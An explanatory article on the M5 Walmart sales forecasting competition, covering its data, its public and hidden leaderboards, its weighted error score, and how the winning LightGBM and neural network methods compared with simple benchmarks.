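# Leaderboard scores and real accuracy in retail forecasting: the M5 competition

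## What the M5 competition asked and how it was run

The M5 competition was a public forecasting contest that ran from March to June 2020. Its organisers, a group around the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis at the University of Nicosia, gave entrants more than five years of daily sales records from ten Walmart stores in the United States. Entrants had to predict how many units of each product each store would sell on each of the next 28 days. Kaggle, an online community that hosts data science contests, collected and scored the forecasts. For three months entrants could follow their scores on a live ranking, the public leaderboard, which covered one four-week period. A final ranking, the private leaderboard, determined the prizes. It covered the next four weeks and stayed hidden until the contest closed.

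The two rankings differed sharply, which makes M5 a good case for studying whether a good score on a public test predicts accuracy in use. Anyone who buys or builds a forecasting model faces this question. A retailer comparing two models often has little more than their past scores, but it will earn or lose money on future weeks. In M5, thousands of teams chose between models using the same data and the same measure of error, and their results on the hidden weeks show how well they chose.

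### The M competitions

M5 was the fifth of the M competitions, which take their letter from Makridakis's name. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series (records of one quantity at regular intervals) and reported that simple methods held up well against sophisticated ones. *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, by Rob Hyndman, recounts that several statisticians did not believe the result, and that one of them, Chris Chatfield, suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were not skilled enough with the sophisticated methods. The pair responded with a contest in which other people supplied the forecasts. Seven took part, and the results, published in 1982 and covering 1,001 series, largely confirmed the earlier ones. M2 (1993) had only 29 series but ran in real time; M3 (2000) had 3,003 series and M4 (2018) had 100,000. Through M3 the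 organisers kept concluding that complexity brought no dependable gain in accuracy. But the two most accurate entries in M4 were complex ones that mixed statistical methods with machine learning, in which a program works out its own prediction rules from data. The six M4 entries that relied on machine learning alone did poorly. M5 then replaced mostly unrelated series with the connected sales of a single company. *The M5 competition*, by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), lists the other novelties, among them information beyond past sales and a focus on intermittent demand, meaning sales with many zero days and occasional purchases.

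### The sales data

The records cover 1,969 days, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. They include 3,049 products in three categories: 1,437 foods, 1,047 household goods and 565 hobby items. Four of the ten stores are in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. Each product in each store has its own series, for a total of 30,490 series.

A retailer also needs forecasts of totals. Restocking a shelf requires a forecast for one product in one store, while a budget may depend on regional sales, as Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) point out in *The future of forecasting competitions*. The organisers therefore summed the product-store series in every way the stores and product groups allowed. Each way of summing is an aggregation level, and the 12 levels together contain 42,840 series.

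| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total of all products in all stores | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department (a subdivision of a category) | 7 |
| 6 | Category in each state | 9 |
| 7 | Department in each state | 21 |
| 8 | Category in each store | 30 |
| 9 | Department in each store | 70 |
| 10 | Product, over all stores | 3,049 |
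| 11 | Product in each state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product in each store | 30,490 |
| | All levels | 42,840 |

Levels 1 to 9 together contain only 154 series, but each of these levels had the same weight in the final score as level 12.

Teams submitted forecasts only for level 12. A complete set contained 853,720 numbers, one for each of 28 days for each of 30,490 series. The forecasts for the other 11 levels were sums of these, so a team's forecast for Texas always equalled the sum of its forecasts for the three Texas stores. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, stress that teams were still free to choose their method. They could forecast every product in every store and add up the results, forecast the grand total and divide it among the products, or start at a level in between.

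Level 12 is the hardest level to forecast. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, sorted its series by the length of the gaps between sales and how much the quantity sold varies. They classed 73.35% as intermittent, with long gaps but fairly steady quantities, and another 17.01% as lumpy, with long gaps and widely varying quantities. Only 6.76% were smooth, and the remaining 2.88% were erratic, with frequent sales in very uneven amounts. About nine in ten series therefore often have days with no sales. Adding up sales across products and stores cancels much of this noise and reveals the trend and weekly pattern.

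Many products were also introduced after January 2011. Half of the product-store series had no more than 1,782 days of history when the final forecasts were due, and the shortest had 96.

Besides the sales themselves, teams received three kinds of information:

- Selling prices, as a weekly average for each product in each store. A missing price meant that the store did not sell the product that week.
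- A calendar with weekdays, holidays and special events, from the Super Bowl to Orthodox Easter.
- The days on which stores in each state could accept payment from SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Many states spread the monthly payments over ten days, with a tenth of recipients paid on each.

The organisers treated the SNAP days as a form of promotion. Walmart keeps its prices consistently low, whereas the two other retailers that Theodorou and colleagues examined use discounts to drive sales.

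### Why a forecaster holds data back

A flexible model can fit past sales almost perfectly and still predict badly, because some of what it has learned is random variation. Out-of-sample testing addresses this by scoring the model on data that played no part in building it. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe the usual division of the data into three parts. The forecaster fits candidate models to the training data, uses the validation data to choose one, and measures its accuracy on the test data.

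The test data have to be separate from the validation data because choosing the model with the best validation score makes that score an unreliable measure of its accuracy. Suppose a forecaster tries 100 equally good models. Their validation scores will still differ, since some happen to suit those particular days, and the best score will overstate how good its model is. This happens even if no model was trained on the validation data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts for smallholder farmers, similarly warns that using test results to choose a model's design, its inputs or even the regions it covers can inflate its reported skill.

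Forecasters have to split sales records by date, training a model on what comes before and testing it on what comes after. In tasks such as sorting photographs, researchers can choose test cases at random. If a forecaster chose days at random, the model could learn from Monday and Wednesday and then be tested on Tuesday, which is easier than real forecasting, where Wednesday has not happened yet. A random split also hides changes in sales over time. Hewamalage and colleagues list trends, seasons and sudden breaks among the reasons why the later part of a series may not resemble the earlier part.

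Setting aside whole stores would not be a substitute, because a model trained on nine stores up to the end of May already contains a good deal of information about May in the tenth. The weather paper makes a similar point about global models, which have in effect been trained on every region up to the last year of their training data.

Cutting the data at one date gives one test period. To get more, a forecaster can move the cut forward and repeat the test, each time forecasting only from earlier data. This is called rolling-origin evaluation. M5 teams could do it privately with the training data, but each official score came from a single period.

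### Two phases, one with feedback and one without

The organisers cut the Walmart record at two dates, which produced three parts.

| Part of the data | Days | Dates of the sales | What teams could see in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 to 1,913 | 29 January 2011 to 24 April 2016 | Everything, from 3 March |
| Public test period | 1,914 to 1,941 | 25 April to 22 May 2016 | Scores only until 31 May; the sales themselves from 1 June |
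| Private test period | 1,942 to 1,969 | 23 May to 19 June 2016 | Nothing until the contest ended on 30 June |

In the first phase, from 3 March to 31 May, a team could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day and see each set's score on the public leaderboard. The organisers offered this feedback because Athanasopoulos and Hyndman had run an online contest with instant scores and found that the feedback significantly improved accuracy (*The value of feedback in forecasting competitions*, 2011).

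The organisers called this the validation phase, and the public test period did serve as validation data, though teams could check their scores on it unusually often. A team could submit five entries a day for 90 days, and so see its score on the same four weeks up to 450 times. Makridakis and colleagues write that teams should ideally use a leaderboard to assess their methods and not to tune them indirectly, but this limit left plenty of room for tuning. A team could also ignore the leaderboard and rely on its own tests on earlier weeks.

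On 1 June the organisers released the actual sales for the public test period. Teams could add these four weeks to their training data, refit or change their models, and forecast the private test period. They could still submit five times a day until 30 June, but they received no scores. Each team had to choose one set of forecasts as its final entry. If it chose none, Kaggle's system used the set that had scored best in the first phase. The organisers wanted to imitate real forecasting, where forecasters don't know the future and have to commit to one forecast.

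The organisers drew the final period at random from about six years of Walmart data, on condition that more than five years remained for training and that the two test periods included at least two special events. The public test period contained Passover, Orthodox Easter, Cinco de Mayo and Mother's Day, while the private one contained Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA basketball finals. A model that handled the first set of events well might still handle the second badly.

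All of these sales were four years old by the time of the contest, so M5 tested forecasts against concealed past sales rather than future ones. This is normal, and 14 of the 17 forecasting competitions that the organisers reviewed in *The future of forecasting competitions* scored entries on concealed data from one fixed starting date. Makridakis and colleagues name the single scoring window there as a drawback of M5, since a few weeks may not represent the rest of the year. They recommend that future contests score forecasts over several periods, if possible spread across at least a full year.

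### Entrants and prizes

M5 had two parallel tracks. In the Accuracy track, teams forecast one number per series and day, and each entry contained 853,720 numbers. In the Uncertainty track, teams used the same series but estimated how far off the forecasts might be. They supplied a median and four ranges meant to contain the actual sales with probabilities of 50, 67, 95 and 99%, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page.

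The Accuracy track drew 7,092 people in 5,507 teams from 101 countries. It paid out half of the $100,000 prize fund: $25,000 for first place, smaller sums down to $2,000 for fifth, and $5,000 for the best student team. YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, came first. To collect a prize, a team had to give the organisers the means to reproduce its forecasts. The organisers later published the winners' code, the full sales data and the forecasts of the top 50 teams in a public archive, Mcompetitions' *M5-methods*, so anyone can rescore those forecasts.

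Teams submitted 88,136 sets of forecasts, about 78% of them while the public leaderboard was live. Most teams submitted only once. 2,939 teams submitted only in the first phase, so they did not use the four weeks of sales released on 1 June. Another 1,134 joined in June, after the live feedback had ended. The remaining 1,434 teams, about a quarter of the field, submitted both with feedback and without it.

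## How the M5 error score works and what it rewards

Kaggle gave each entry a single score, which was a weighted average of its errors on the 42,840 series. The organisers therefore had to decide how to measure an error and how much weight to give each series. Both decisions influenced who won, and a team that did well under these rules could do poorly under others.

### The error on one series

The measure for a single series is the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE:

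$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of }(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2\text{ over the forecast days}}{\text{average of }(y_t-y_{t-1})^2\text{ over the past days}}}$$

Here *y* is actual sales on day *t*, and *ŷ* is the forecast for that day. The top of the fraction is the average squared forecast error over the 28 days that teams had to forecast. The bottom is the average squared change in sales from one day to the next in the past record. This equals the average squared error of the naive method, which always predicts that tomorrow's sales will equal today's.

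Dividing by the naive error puts all the series on a common scale. An error of 50 units would be huge for one product in one store but trivial for the combined sales of ten stores, so an average of raw errors would mostly reflect the largest series.

The organisers counted past days only from a product's first sale. Otherwise, the empty years before a late launch would have counted as a long run of perfect naive forecasts, shrinking the denominator and making the error look far too large. A scale based on past sales can still fit badly. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) name values close to zero and abrupt changes in the sales history as possible problems.

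An RMSSE of 1 means that a model's errors were as large as the naive method's typical one-day error in the past. The comparison is demanding because the model has to forecast up to 28 days ahead. When the organisers used the naive method to forecast all 28 days, by repeating the last known day's sales, it scored 1.752 over all levels.

What counts as a good score also depends on the level. Total sales follow a weekly pattern, so a forecaster who knows it can easily beat the naive method, which repeats yesterday's figure. Makridakis and colleagues also tested a seasonal naive method, which repeats sales from the same day the week before. On total sales, it cut the naive method's error by 72%, from 1.967 to 0.560. On single products in single stores, where most of the daily variation is noise, it cut the error by only 6%, from 1.253 to 1.176.

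The formula weights all 28 days equally. At most of the higher levels, the top 50 teams were about as accurate at the end of the four weeks as at the beginning. At levels 10 to 12, which cover individual products, their errors grew markedly over the period. Errors were also larger at weekends, and Makridakis and colleagues conclude that even the best teams missed part of the weekly pattern.

### Why the organisers squared the errors

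Absolute error, the distance between forecast and sales, has a serious flaw on intermittent series, even though it seems a more natural choice. A small invented example can show this.

Suppose a product sells nothing on seven days out of ten and three units on each of the other three, an average of 0.9 units a day. Forecasting zero every day gives an average absolute error of 0.9, while forecasting 0.9 every day gives 1.26. Zero is the better forecast by this measure, although a shop that relied on it would never stock the product. Squaring the errors reverses the order, with an average of 2.7 for the forecast of zero and 1.89 for the forecast of 0.9.

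The median minimises absolute error and the mean minimises squared error. Any product that sells on fewer than half of all days has median daily sales of zero. About nine in ten product-store series often have days without sales, so scoring by absolute error would have rewarded many forecasts at or near zero. The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, so they squared the errors. Means also add up correctly, because a department's average sales are the sum of its products' average sales. The same is not true of medians, since a hundred products can each have a median of zero even though the department sells dozens of units every day.

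Hewamalage and colleagues found the same problem on the M5 data with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, a common measure. They multiplied each leading team's forecasts by constants between 0 and 2 to find which gave the lowest error. At level 12, the best constant was zero for every team. M4 had used this measure, but its series were mostly free of the long gaps found in the Walmart data.

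Squaring also has drawbacks. Missing by ten units on one day adds as much to the sum as missing by one unit on each of 100 days, so a few bad days can dominate the error on a series. And a store that orders only its average demand will often run out. Only the Uncertainty track, which had its own score, addressed that risk.

### From 42,840 errors to one score

The final score is the weighted root mean squared scaled error, or WRMSSE. It is a weighted sum of the errors on all the series, and lower is better:

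$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12}\times\frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

Within a level, the weight *w* of a series is proportional to its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data, calculated as units sold multiplied by price. If a product sold nothing in those four weeks, its own series has zero weight. The earlier M competitions weighted every series equally.

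The factor of one twelfth gives the 12 aggregation levels equal weight. Each level contains all the sales exactly once, so the dollar shares within it add up to one.

The total, which is the only series at level 1, receives a twelfth of the score, and the 30,490 product-store series at level 12 together receive another twelfth. The total therefore weighs about 30,000 times as much as the average level 12 series. Levels 1 to 9 carry three quarters of the score, and the three product levels carry the remaining quarter.

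In an invented example, product A brings in 80% of sales and product B 20%. The individual products and their total are two levels with equal weight.

| Series | Weight in the score | RMSSE, first forecast | RMSSE, second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total of A and B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.66** | **0.56** |

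For the first forecast, the product level has an average error of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.92. Averaging this with the error of 0.4 on the total gives a score of 0.66. The second forecast halves the error on the total and changes nothing else, which lowers the score to 0.56. To gain as much from the products alone, a forecaster would have to cut the errors on both A and B by more than a fifth.

The total forecast can improve even when neither product's forecast does, because errors on different products can cancel. If the forecasts for A and B are both three units too high, the total is six units too high. If A's forecast is three units too high and B's is three units too low, the total is exactly right, though each product's forecast is still off by three units.

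If *a* and *b* are the errors on the two products, the squared error on the total is (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The last term is positive when the errors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, write this out for any number of products. The expected squared error of a summed forecast is the sum of the products' own expected squared errors plus a term for every pair of products that measures how far their errors move together. With 30,490 series, there are about 465 million pairs. Even a slight tendency to err in the same direction, for instance because a model's growth forecasts are too low everywhere, can therefore add more to the total's expected squared error than all the products' own squared errors do.

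Most M5 teams trained their models on the product-store series. As Ma and Fildes point out, this training reduces each product's own error but ignores how the errors of pairs of products combine. A team could therefore forecast the individual series very well and still have its errors add up in the totals, which carried most of the weight in the score.

### Which teams led at which level

No team had the best score at every level. The table shows the scores at each level for the winner, YeonJun Im; the runner-up, Matthias Anderer; and golubyatniks, the team that finished 48th. The second column shows the best score among the top 50 teams at that level, with that team's final place.

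| Level | Best in the top 50 | Im (1st) | Anderer (2nd) | golubyatniks (48th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.162 (28th) | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.359 |
| 2 State | 0.294 (2nd) | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.413 |
| 3 Store | 0.400 (1st) | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.455 |
| 4 Category | 0.246 (2nd) | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.387 |
| 5 Department | 0.349 (2nd) | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.434 |
| 6 Category in each state | 0.381 (2nd) | 0.390 | 0.381 | 0.466 |
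| 7 Department in each state | 0.474 (1st) | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| 8 Category in each store | 0.480 (1st) | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.521 |
| 9 Department in each store | 0.573 (1st) | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| 10 Product | 0.950 (3rd) | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.956 |
| 11 Product in each state | 0.917 (3rd) | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| 12 Product in each store | 0.875 (6th) | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.879 |
| All levels | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.576 |

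Im led at levels 3, 7, 8 and 9 only. At levels 10, 11 and 12, Im came 13th, 12th and 11th among the top 50. Anderer led at four of the upper levels but came 48th at level 12. Anderer's method adjusts the product forecasts until their sums match separate forecasts for the upper levels. *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (2021), a paper with Anderer as first author, describes deliberately accepting some suboptimal forecasts at the lower levels in exchange for accuracy at the top.

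The forecasts from golubyatniks were more accurate than Im's at all three product levels, but the team finished 47 places lower because its errors on the upper levels were much larger. Its error on total sales was 80% higher than Im's.

The upper levels had more influence on the ranking than their equal weights suggest, because the teams' scores differed more there. Among the top 50, scores ranged from 0.162 to 0.359 on total sales, but only from 0.875 to 0.912 on the product-store series at level 12. Since each level counted for one twelfth of the final score, these differences could move a team's final score by 0.016 at the top level and 0.003 at level 12. The gap between first and 50th place was 0.056. Teams therefore had much more to gain from better forecasts of the total than of the product-store series, where no one could predict most of the variation.

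The lower levels still affected the top of the ranking. Averaged over levels 1 to 9, Anderer's score was slightly better than Im's, at 0.383 against 0.385, but Im won by scoring better at the product levels. Daniela A, the team with the best forecast of the total, finished 28th and won no prize, partly because it scored 0.679 at level 9, where Im scored 0.573.

Taking the best score at every level would give 0.508, which is 2.3% better than Im's score. A retailer could not simply combine these forecasts, because one team's product forecasts would not add up to another team's totals. Makridakis and colleagues found that a plain average of the forecasts from the five teams that led at one or more levels scored 0.510, and such an average does add up. They knew which five teams to include only because the contest was over.

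### A ranking in which every series counts once

The organisers also compared the teams without the weights. They ranked the top 50 teams by RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series, then averaged each team's ranks. They included their best simple benchmark, ES_bu, which applies exponential smoothing (a forecast from past sales in which recent days count most) to each product in each store and sums the results. A statistical test called multiple comparisons with the best then gave each average rank a margin of uncertainty. Under this test, a method is significantly worse than the best one if their margins do not overlap.

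In this ranking, the teams that had finished 8th, 10th and 11th took the first three places, and golubyatniks, which had finished 48th, came fifth. Of the five prize winners, Im came 13th, Anderer came 47th, and the other three came 6th, 17th and 29th. ES_bu had a better average rank than nine of the 50 teams, including Anderer's.

In M4, the five most accurate entries by the official score were also the top five by average rank. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the break from this pattern in M5 to the dollar weights. They say the winning teams concentrated on expensive and fast-selling products and were less accurate on the rest. But the equal weighting of the levels seems to have mattered more. The level 12 scores include the dollar weights, yet Im ranks 11th and Anderer 48th on them, almost exactly where they stand by average rank. Because 99.6% of all series belong to the three product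 levels, a ranking that counts every series once depends almost entirely on product forecasts.

Average ranks ignore the size of the differences, so a team that is slightly better on most products and badly wrong on a few important ones will still rank well. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, made a similar count and found that Im's forecasts had a lower squared error than ES_bu on only 58.5% of series. For Anderer the figure was 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to Anderer's use of whole-number forecasts. A product that sells 0.4 units a day on average has no good whole-number forecast under squared error. Still, 6.7% is hard to reconcile with the organisers' average ranks, in which Anderer is only six places below ES_bu, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

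### Whether the weights were the right ones

Makridakis and colleagues defend the dollar weights by arguing that a retailer loses more from a bad forecast of a product that brings in a lot of money, so a useful method should have its smallest errors on those products. They weight the levels equally because every level adds up to the same dollar sales and, since M5 was not about any one decision, they saw no obvious reason to favour one level over another.

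This weighting is reasonable, though no weighting would be neutral. If the organisers had counted every series equally, the total would have been one series among 42,840, and accuracy on the states, stores and departments that matter for budgets would have had almost no effect on the prizes. Hewamalage and colleagues note that there are many options between these two extremes. In a version of the score with only the top and bottom levels, giving the total a weight of 5% would still make it about 1,500 times as important as an average product-store series. Other error measures would also have ranked the top teams differently.

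The objection is that retailers make most of their daily forecasts to restock shelves. Kolassa, who works on forecasting at the software company SAP, calls level 12 the most relevant level for this task, and it accounted for a twelfth of the M5 score. According to Ma and Fildes, earlier Kaggle contests on grocery sales had scored only forecasts for products in stores. By that standard, wyzJack, the team that finished sixth, would have won M5.

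A retailer reading the M5 results therefore needs to look at the scores for the level at which it makes its own decisions. For restocking, the choice among the top 50 methods made little difference, since the best and worst scores at level 12 were only about 4% apart. For the total sales of all ten stores, the worst error was more than twice the best. But this larger gap comes from one series over four weeks, so each team's score on the total, which counted for a twelfth of its final score, depended on just 28 daily errors.

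## How the winning forecasts were made and how far they beat simple methods

Four of the five prize-winning teams in the Accuracy track made their product forecasts with LightGBM, an open-source program for gradient-boosted decision trees. The third-placed team used neural networks. All five beat ES_bu, the organisers' best simple benchmark, by more than 20%, but most teams did not beat it. The winners' margins combine very large gains on total sales with small gains on single products.

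### How boosted trees forecast sales

LightGBM learns from a table. In M5, each row described one product in one store on one day. One column held that day's sales, which the model had to predict, and the others held the inputs for the prediction, called features. These typically included lagged sales (sales a fixed number of days earlier), averages over recent weeks, the price and its changes, the weekday, special events and SNAP days.

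A decision tree sorts the rows into groups using yes-or-no questions about the features, and predicts the average of each group. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors remaining after the earlier ones. In the invented example below, each tree uses one question.

| Day | Actual sales | Starting forecast | After tree 1 (Saturday?) | After tree 2 (price cut?) |
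|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, normal price | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weekday, price cut | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Saturday, normal price | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Saturday, price cut | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The starting forecast is the average sales over the four days. It is two units too high on a typical weekday and two units too low on a typical Saturday, so the first tree subtracts two units on weekdays and adds two on Saturdays. The second tree corrects for price in the same way. The sum of the squared errors falls from 36 to 20 and then to 4. A third tree that split on both day and price could remove the remaining error, because it could account for a price cut raising sales more on a Saturday. Real models use thousands of trees with many splits each, and they add only a fraction of each correction to avoid fitting random variation too quickly.

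The leading M5 teams trained global models, which learn from many series at once, rather than a separate model for each series. This helps most when a product has a short sales history. A product that had been on sale for only 96 days had no Memorial Day in its own data, but a global model could learn the holiday's effect on sales from other products. The teams then added up the product forecasts to get forecasts for higher levels. Ma and Fildes call this combination the global bottom-up approach.

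Lagged sales are harder to use for the later days of a 28-day forecast. For day 28, the sales of the preceding 27 days are still unknown. Recursive forecasting fills the gap with the model's own forecasts, so an error on an early day can spread to later ones. Direct forecasting avoids this by using only sales that are known at the start, but the most recent sales it can use for day 28 are 28 days old.

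Three of the five winning teams also trained their models with a Tweedie loss. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and this one comes from the Tweedie distribution, which suits quantities that are often exactly zero and occasionally large. Such a distribution arises, for example, if a random number of customers arrive each day and each buys a random amount. It ties the variance of sales to their expected level:

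$$\text{Var}(y) = \varphi\,\mu^{p}, \qquad 1 < p < 2$$

Here *μ* is expected sales, *φ* sets the overall amount of variation, and the modeller chooses *p*. If *p* is 1.5, a product that sells 100 times as fast as another has 1,000 times the variance, so its typical deviations are about 32 times as large. The Tweedie loss then penalises a miss of one unit on the slow product about as much as a miss of 32 units on the fast one. Under squared error, the larger miss would count about 1,000 times as much. The Tweedie loss is still lowest on average when the forecast equals expected sales, which is also the forecast the M5 score rewarded.

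In *Forecasting with trees* (2021), Januschowski, Wang and colleagues attribute LightGBM's popularity mainly to its ease of use. It handles missing values, needs no rescaling of features and works well with its default settings. Teams could therefore spend their time on features, testing and averaging instead of tuning the algorithm. One team finished 59th with LightGBM and very little work on features. Neural networks needed more care. When Januschowski and colleagues ran the DeepAR network on the product-store series with default settings, its average error over a range of forecast quantiles was 0.440. Changing only the assumed distribution of sales reduced the error to 0.347, close to the 0.336 of the Uncertainty track's winner.

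### The winner's 220 models

YeonJun Im (spelled "In" on the published paper) grouped the product-store series in three ways: by store (10 groups), by category within each store (30) and by department within each store (70). Im trained one direct and one recursive LightGBM model for each group, 220 models in all. The final forecast for each series was the simple average of the forecasts from the six models that covered it. For a food product in a Californian store, two of the six were trained on all the products in that store, two on its foods and two on the product's own department there.

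In and Jung (2022), in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*, attribute the accuracy of the method to the way the direct and recursive models complemented each other. The benefit of averaging depends on how far the models' errors differ. If each of six models has an error variance of *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the averaged forecast's error is

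$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{6}\right)$$

If the six models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts cuts the error variance by 17% and the typical error by about 9%, but if the correlation is 1, averaging doesn't help. Training on different groups of series and forecasting in two ways makes the models' errors less alike, but averaging can't remove an error that all six share, such as missing a general rise in sales.

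Much of the code was public. Wellens, Udenio and Boute report in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* that Im started from a notebook that a Kaggle user had shared during the contest. The notebook trained one recursive LightGBM model per store, and Im used it with minor changes and added five variants. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, took features and settings from another notebook by the same user, Konstantin Yakovlev. Every team could read this code, so access to it cannot explain why these two came first and second. Im mainly contributed the choice of groups, the averaging and a careful check on four earlier 28-day periods. Makridakis and colleagues say that Im had little experience in forecasting sales.

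The winning method takes a lot of computation. Wellens and colleagues count 660,000 decision trees in it, or 3,000 per model, and report that training one recursive model for a single store took 10 to 20 minutes on a server that cost about €11,000. Extending the method to Walmart's 10,500 stores would require 231,000 models, even if it covered only the 3,049 products in the M5 data.

### Second to fifth place

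The other four winning entries used fewer models than Im's, and two of them corrected the overall level of their forecasts in a separate step.

| Place | Team | Models | Method for the 28 days | Correction of the overall level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YeonJun Im | 220 LightGBM models, six averaged per series | Direct and recursive | None reported | 0.520 |
| 2 | Matthias Anderer | 50 LightGBM models, five averaged per series | Direct, without lagged sales | Matched to a separate forecast of total sales | 0.528 |
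| 3 | Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 43 neural networks, all averaged | Recursive | None reported | 0.536 |
| 4 | Masanori Miyahara | 40 LightGBM models, one per store and week | Direct | None reported | 0.536 |
| 5 | Alan Lahoud | 7 LightGBM models, one per department | Recursive | Scaled to match the previous 28 days | 0.536 |

Anderer's LightGBM models predicted from prices, the calendar and the identity of the product. They didn't use lagged sales, so their inputs contained little information about whether sales had recently risen or fallen. Anderer therefore forecast total sales separately with N-BEATS, a neural network that used only past totals, and adjusted the LightGBM models to match that forecast.

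Anderer made the adjustment with what *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* calls a loss multiplier. During training, LightGBM repeatedly corrects forecasts that are too low or too high. Anderer multiplied every upward correction by a constant, which lowers the model's forecasts if it is below 1 and raises them if it is above 1. For the final entry, Anderer trained five models per store, with constants of 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and averaged their forecasts. The organisers' paper describes these constants as adjustments to finished forecasts, but in Anderer's account they act during training.

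The constants suited only one period. Once the actual sales were available, Anderer found that the best constant for the public test period would have been 1.16, which raises forecasts, whereas all five constants in the final entry lowered them.

Lahoud, whose entry placed fifth among 5,507 teams, used multipliers in the more usual sense, as constants that scale finished forecasts. Lahoud assumed that each department in each store would sell as much per day, on average, over the next 28 days as it had over the previous 28, and scaled the models' product forecasts to match. The tree models therefore determined only how those sales were divided among products and days.

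Makridakis and colleagues list the benefit of such adjustments among the three main new findings of M5, but the evidence is thin. Three of the five winners reported no such adjustment, and a high rank does not show how an entry that used one would have scored without it. The organisers also write that the value of these adjustments needs further study.

The two remaining winners relied on their models to set the forecast level. Miyahara trained a separate model for each store and each of the four weeks, with features similar to Im's, and did not tune the training settings. Jeon and Seong used neural networks that process a series day by day and carry information from earlier days forward. The networks used about 100 features and a Tweedie loss, which Jeon and Seong had to program themselves because the available neural network forecasting software did not include it.

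Less is known about the rest of the top 50. The organisers wrote to all of these teams but obtained descriptions of only 17 methods, nearly all built on LightGBM. The organisers state that all 50 teams used machine learning, and Wellens and colleagues count 45 that trained LightGBM on groups of series, but the published descriptions are too few to confirm either claim.

### The organisers' 24 benchmarks

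To show what simple methods could achieve, Makridakis and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on the same weeks: 16 statistical methods, four machine learning methods and four averages of two methods. The best was ES_bu, which rests on exponential smoothing. In its simplest form, exponential smoothing updates a forecast with each new day of sales:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t$$

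If the forecast was 2 units, the product sold 5 and *α* is 0.2, the next forecast is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Other versions add a trend or a weekly pattern. For each product-store series, ES_bu selects the version that fits past sales best after a penalty for complexity. It uses no prices, events or SNAP days.

The table compares ES_bu with some of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How it forecasts | Total sales (level 1) | Product in each store (level 12) | All levels |
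|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES_bu | Exponential smoothing of each product-store series, summed upwards | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| ESX | Exponential smoothing of total sales with two calendar features, split downwards | 0.350 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| ES_td | The same without the calendar features | 0.470 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats sales from the same day of the previous week | 0.560 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
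| Croston's method | Smooths the size of purchases and the gaps between them separately | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| Global random forest | Averages 500 decision trees trained across all series | 1.062 | 0.932 | 1.065 |

Croston's method is standard for intermittent demand and does fairly well on single products. But it does not model the weekly pattern, so it fails on totals.

The four machine learning benchmarks scored between 0.961 and 1.065, all worse than repeating last week's sales. They predicted mainly from the last 14 days of sales, without prices or calendar features. The global random forest, a model built from decision trees, did worse than every other benchmark except the naive method. Machine learning did not guarantee accuracy in M5, even with global training. The winners gave their models far more information and tested them more carefully.

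Averaging ES_bu with either of two other methods worsened its overall score, although Makridakis and colleagues also cite the benchmarks as proof that averaging forecasts improves accuracy. Averaging it with ES_td gave 0.682, and averaging it with a bottom-up version of ARIMA, another family of statistical models, gave 0.723. Both combined forecasts did rank better than ES_bu on average, and they were as accurate or slightly more accurate at the three product levels.

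### The winner's skill at each level

Skill is the proportional reduction in error relative to a named benchmark:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the method}}{\text{score of the benchmark}}$$

A method with zero skill matches the benchmark's score, and one with negative skill does worse than the benchmark. Im's skill is 1 − 0.520/0.671, or about 22.5%. The organisers report 22.4%, which they calculated from unrounded scores. The other four winners had skills of 21.3%, 20.2%, 20.1% and 20.1%.

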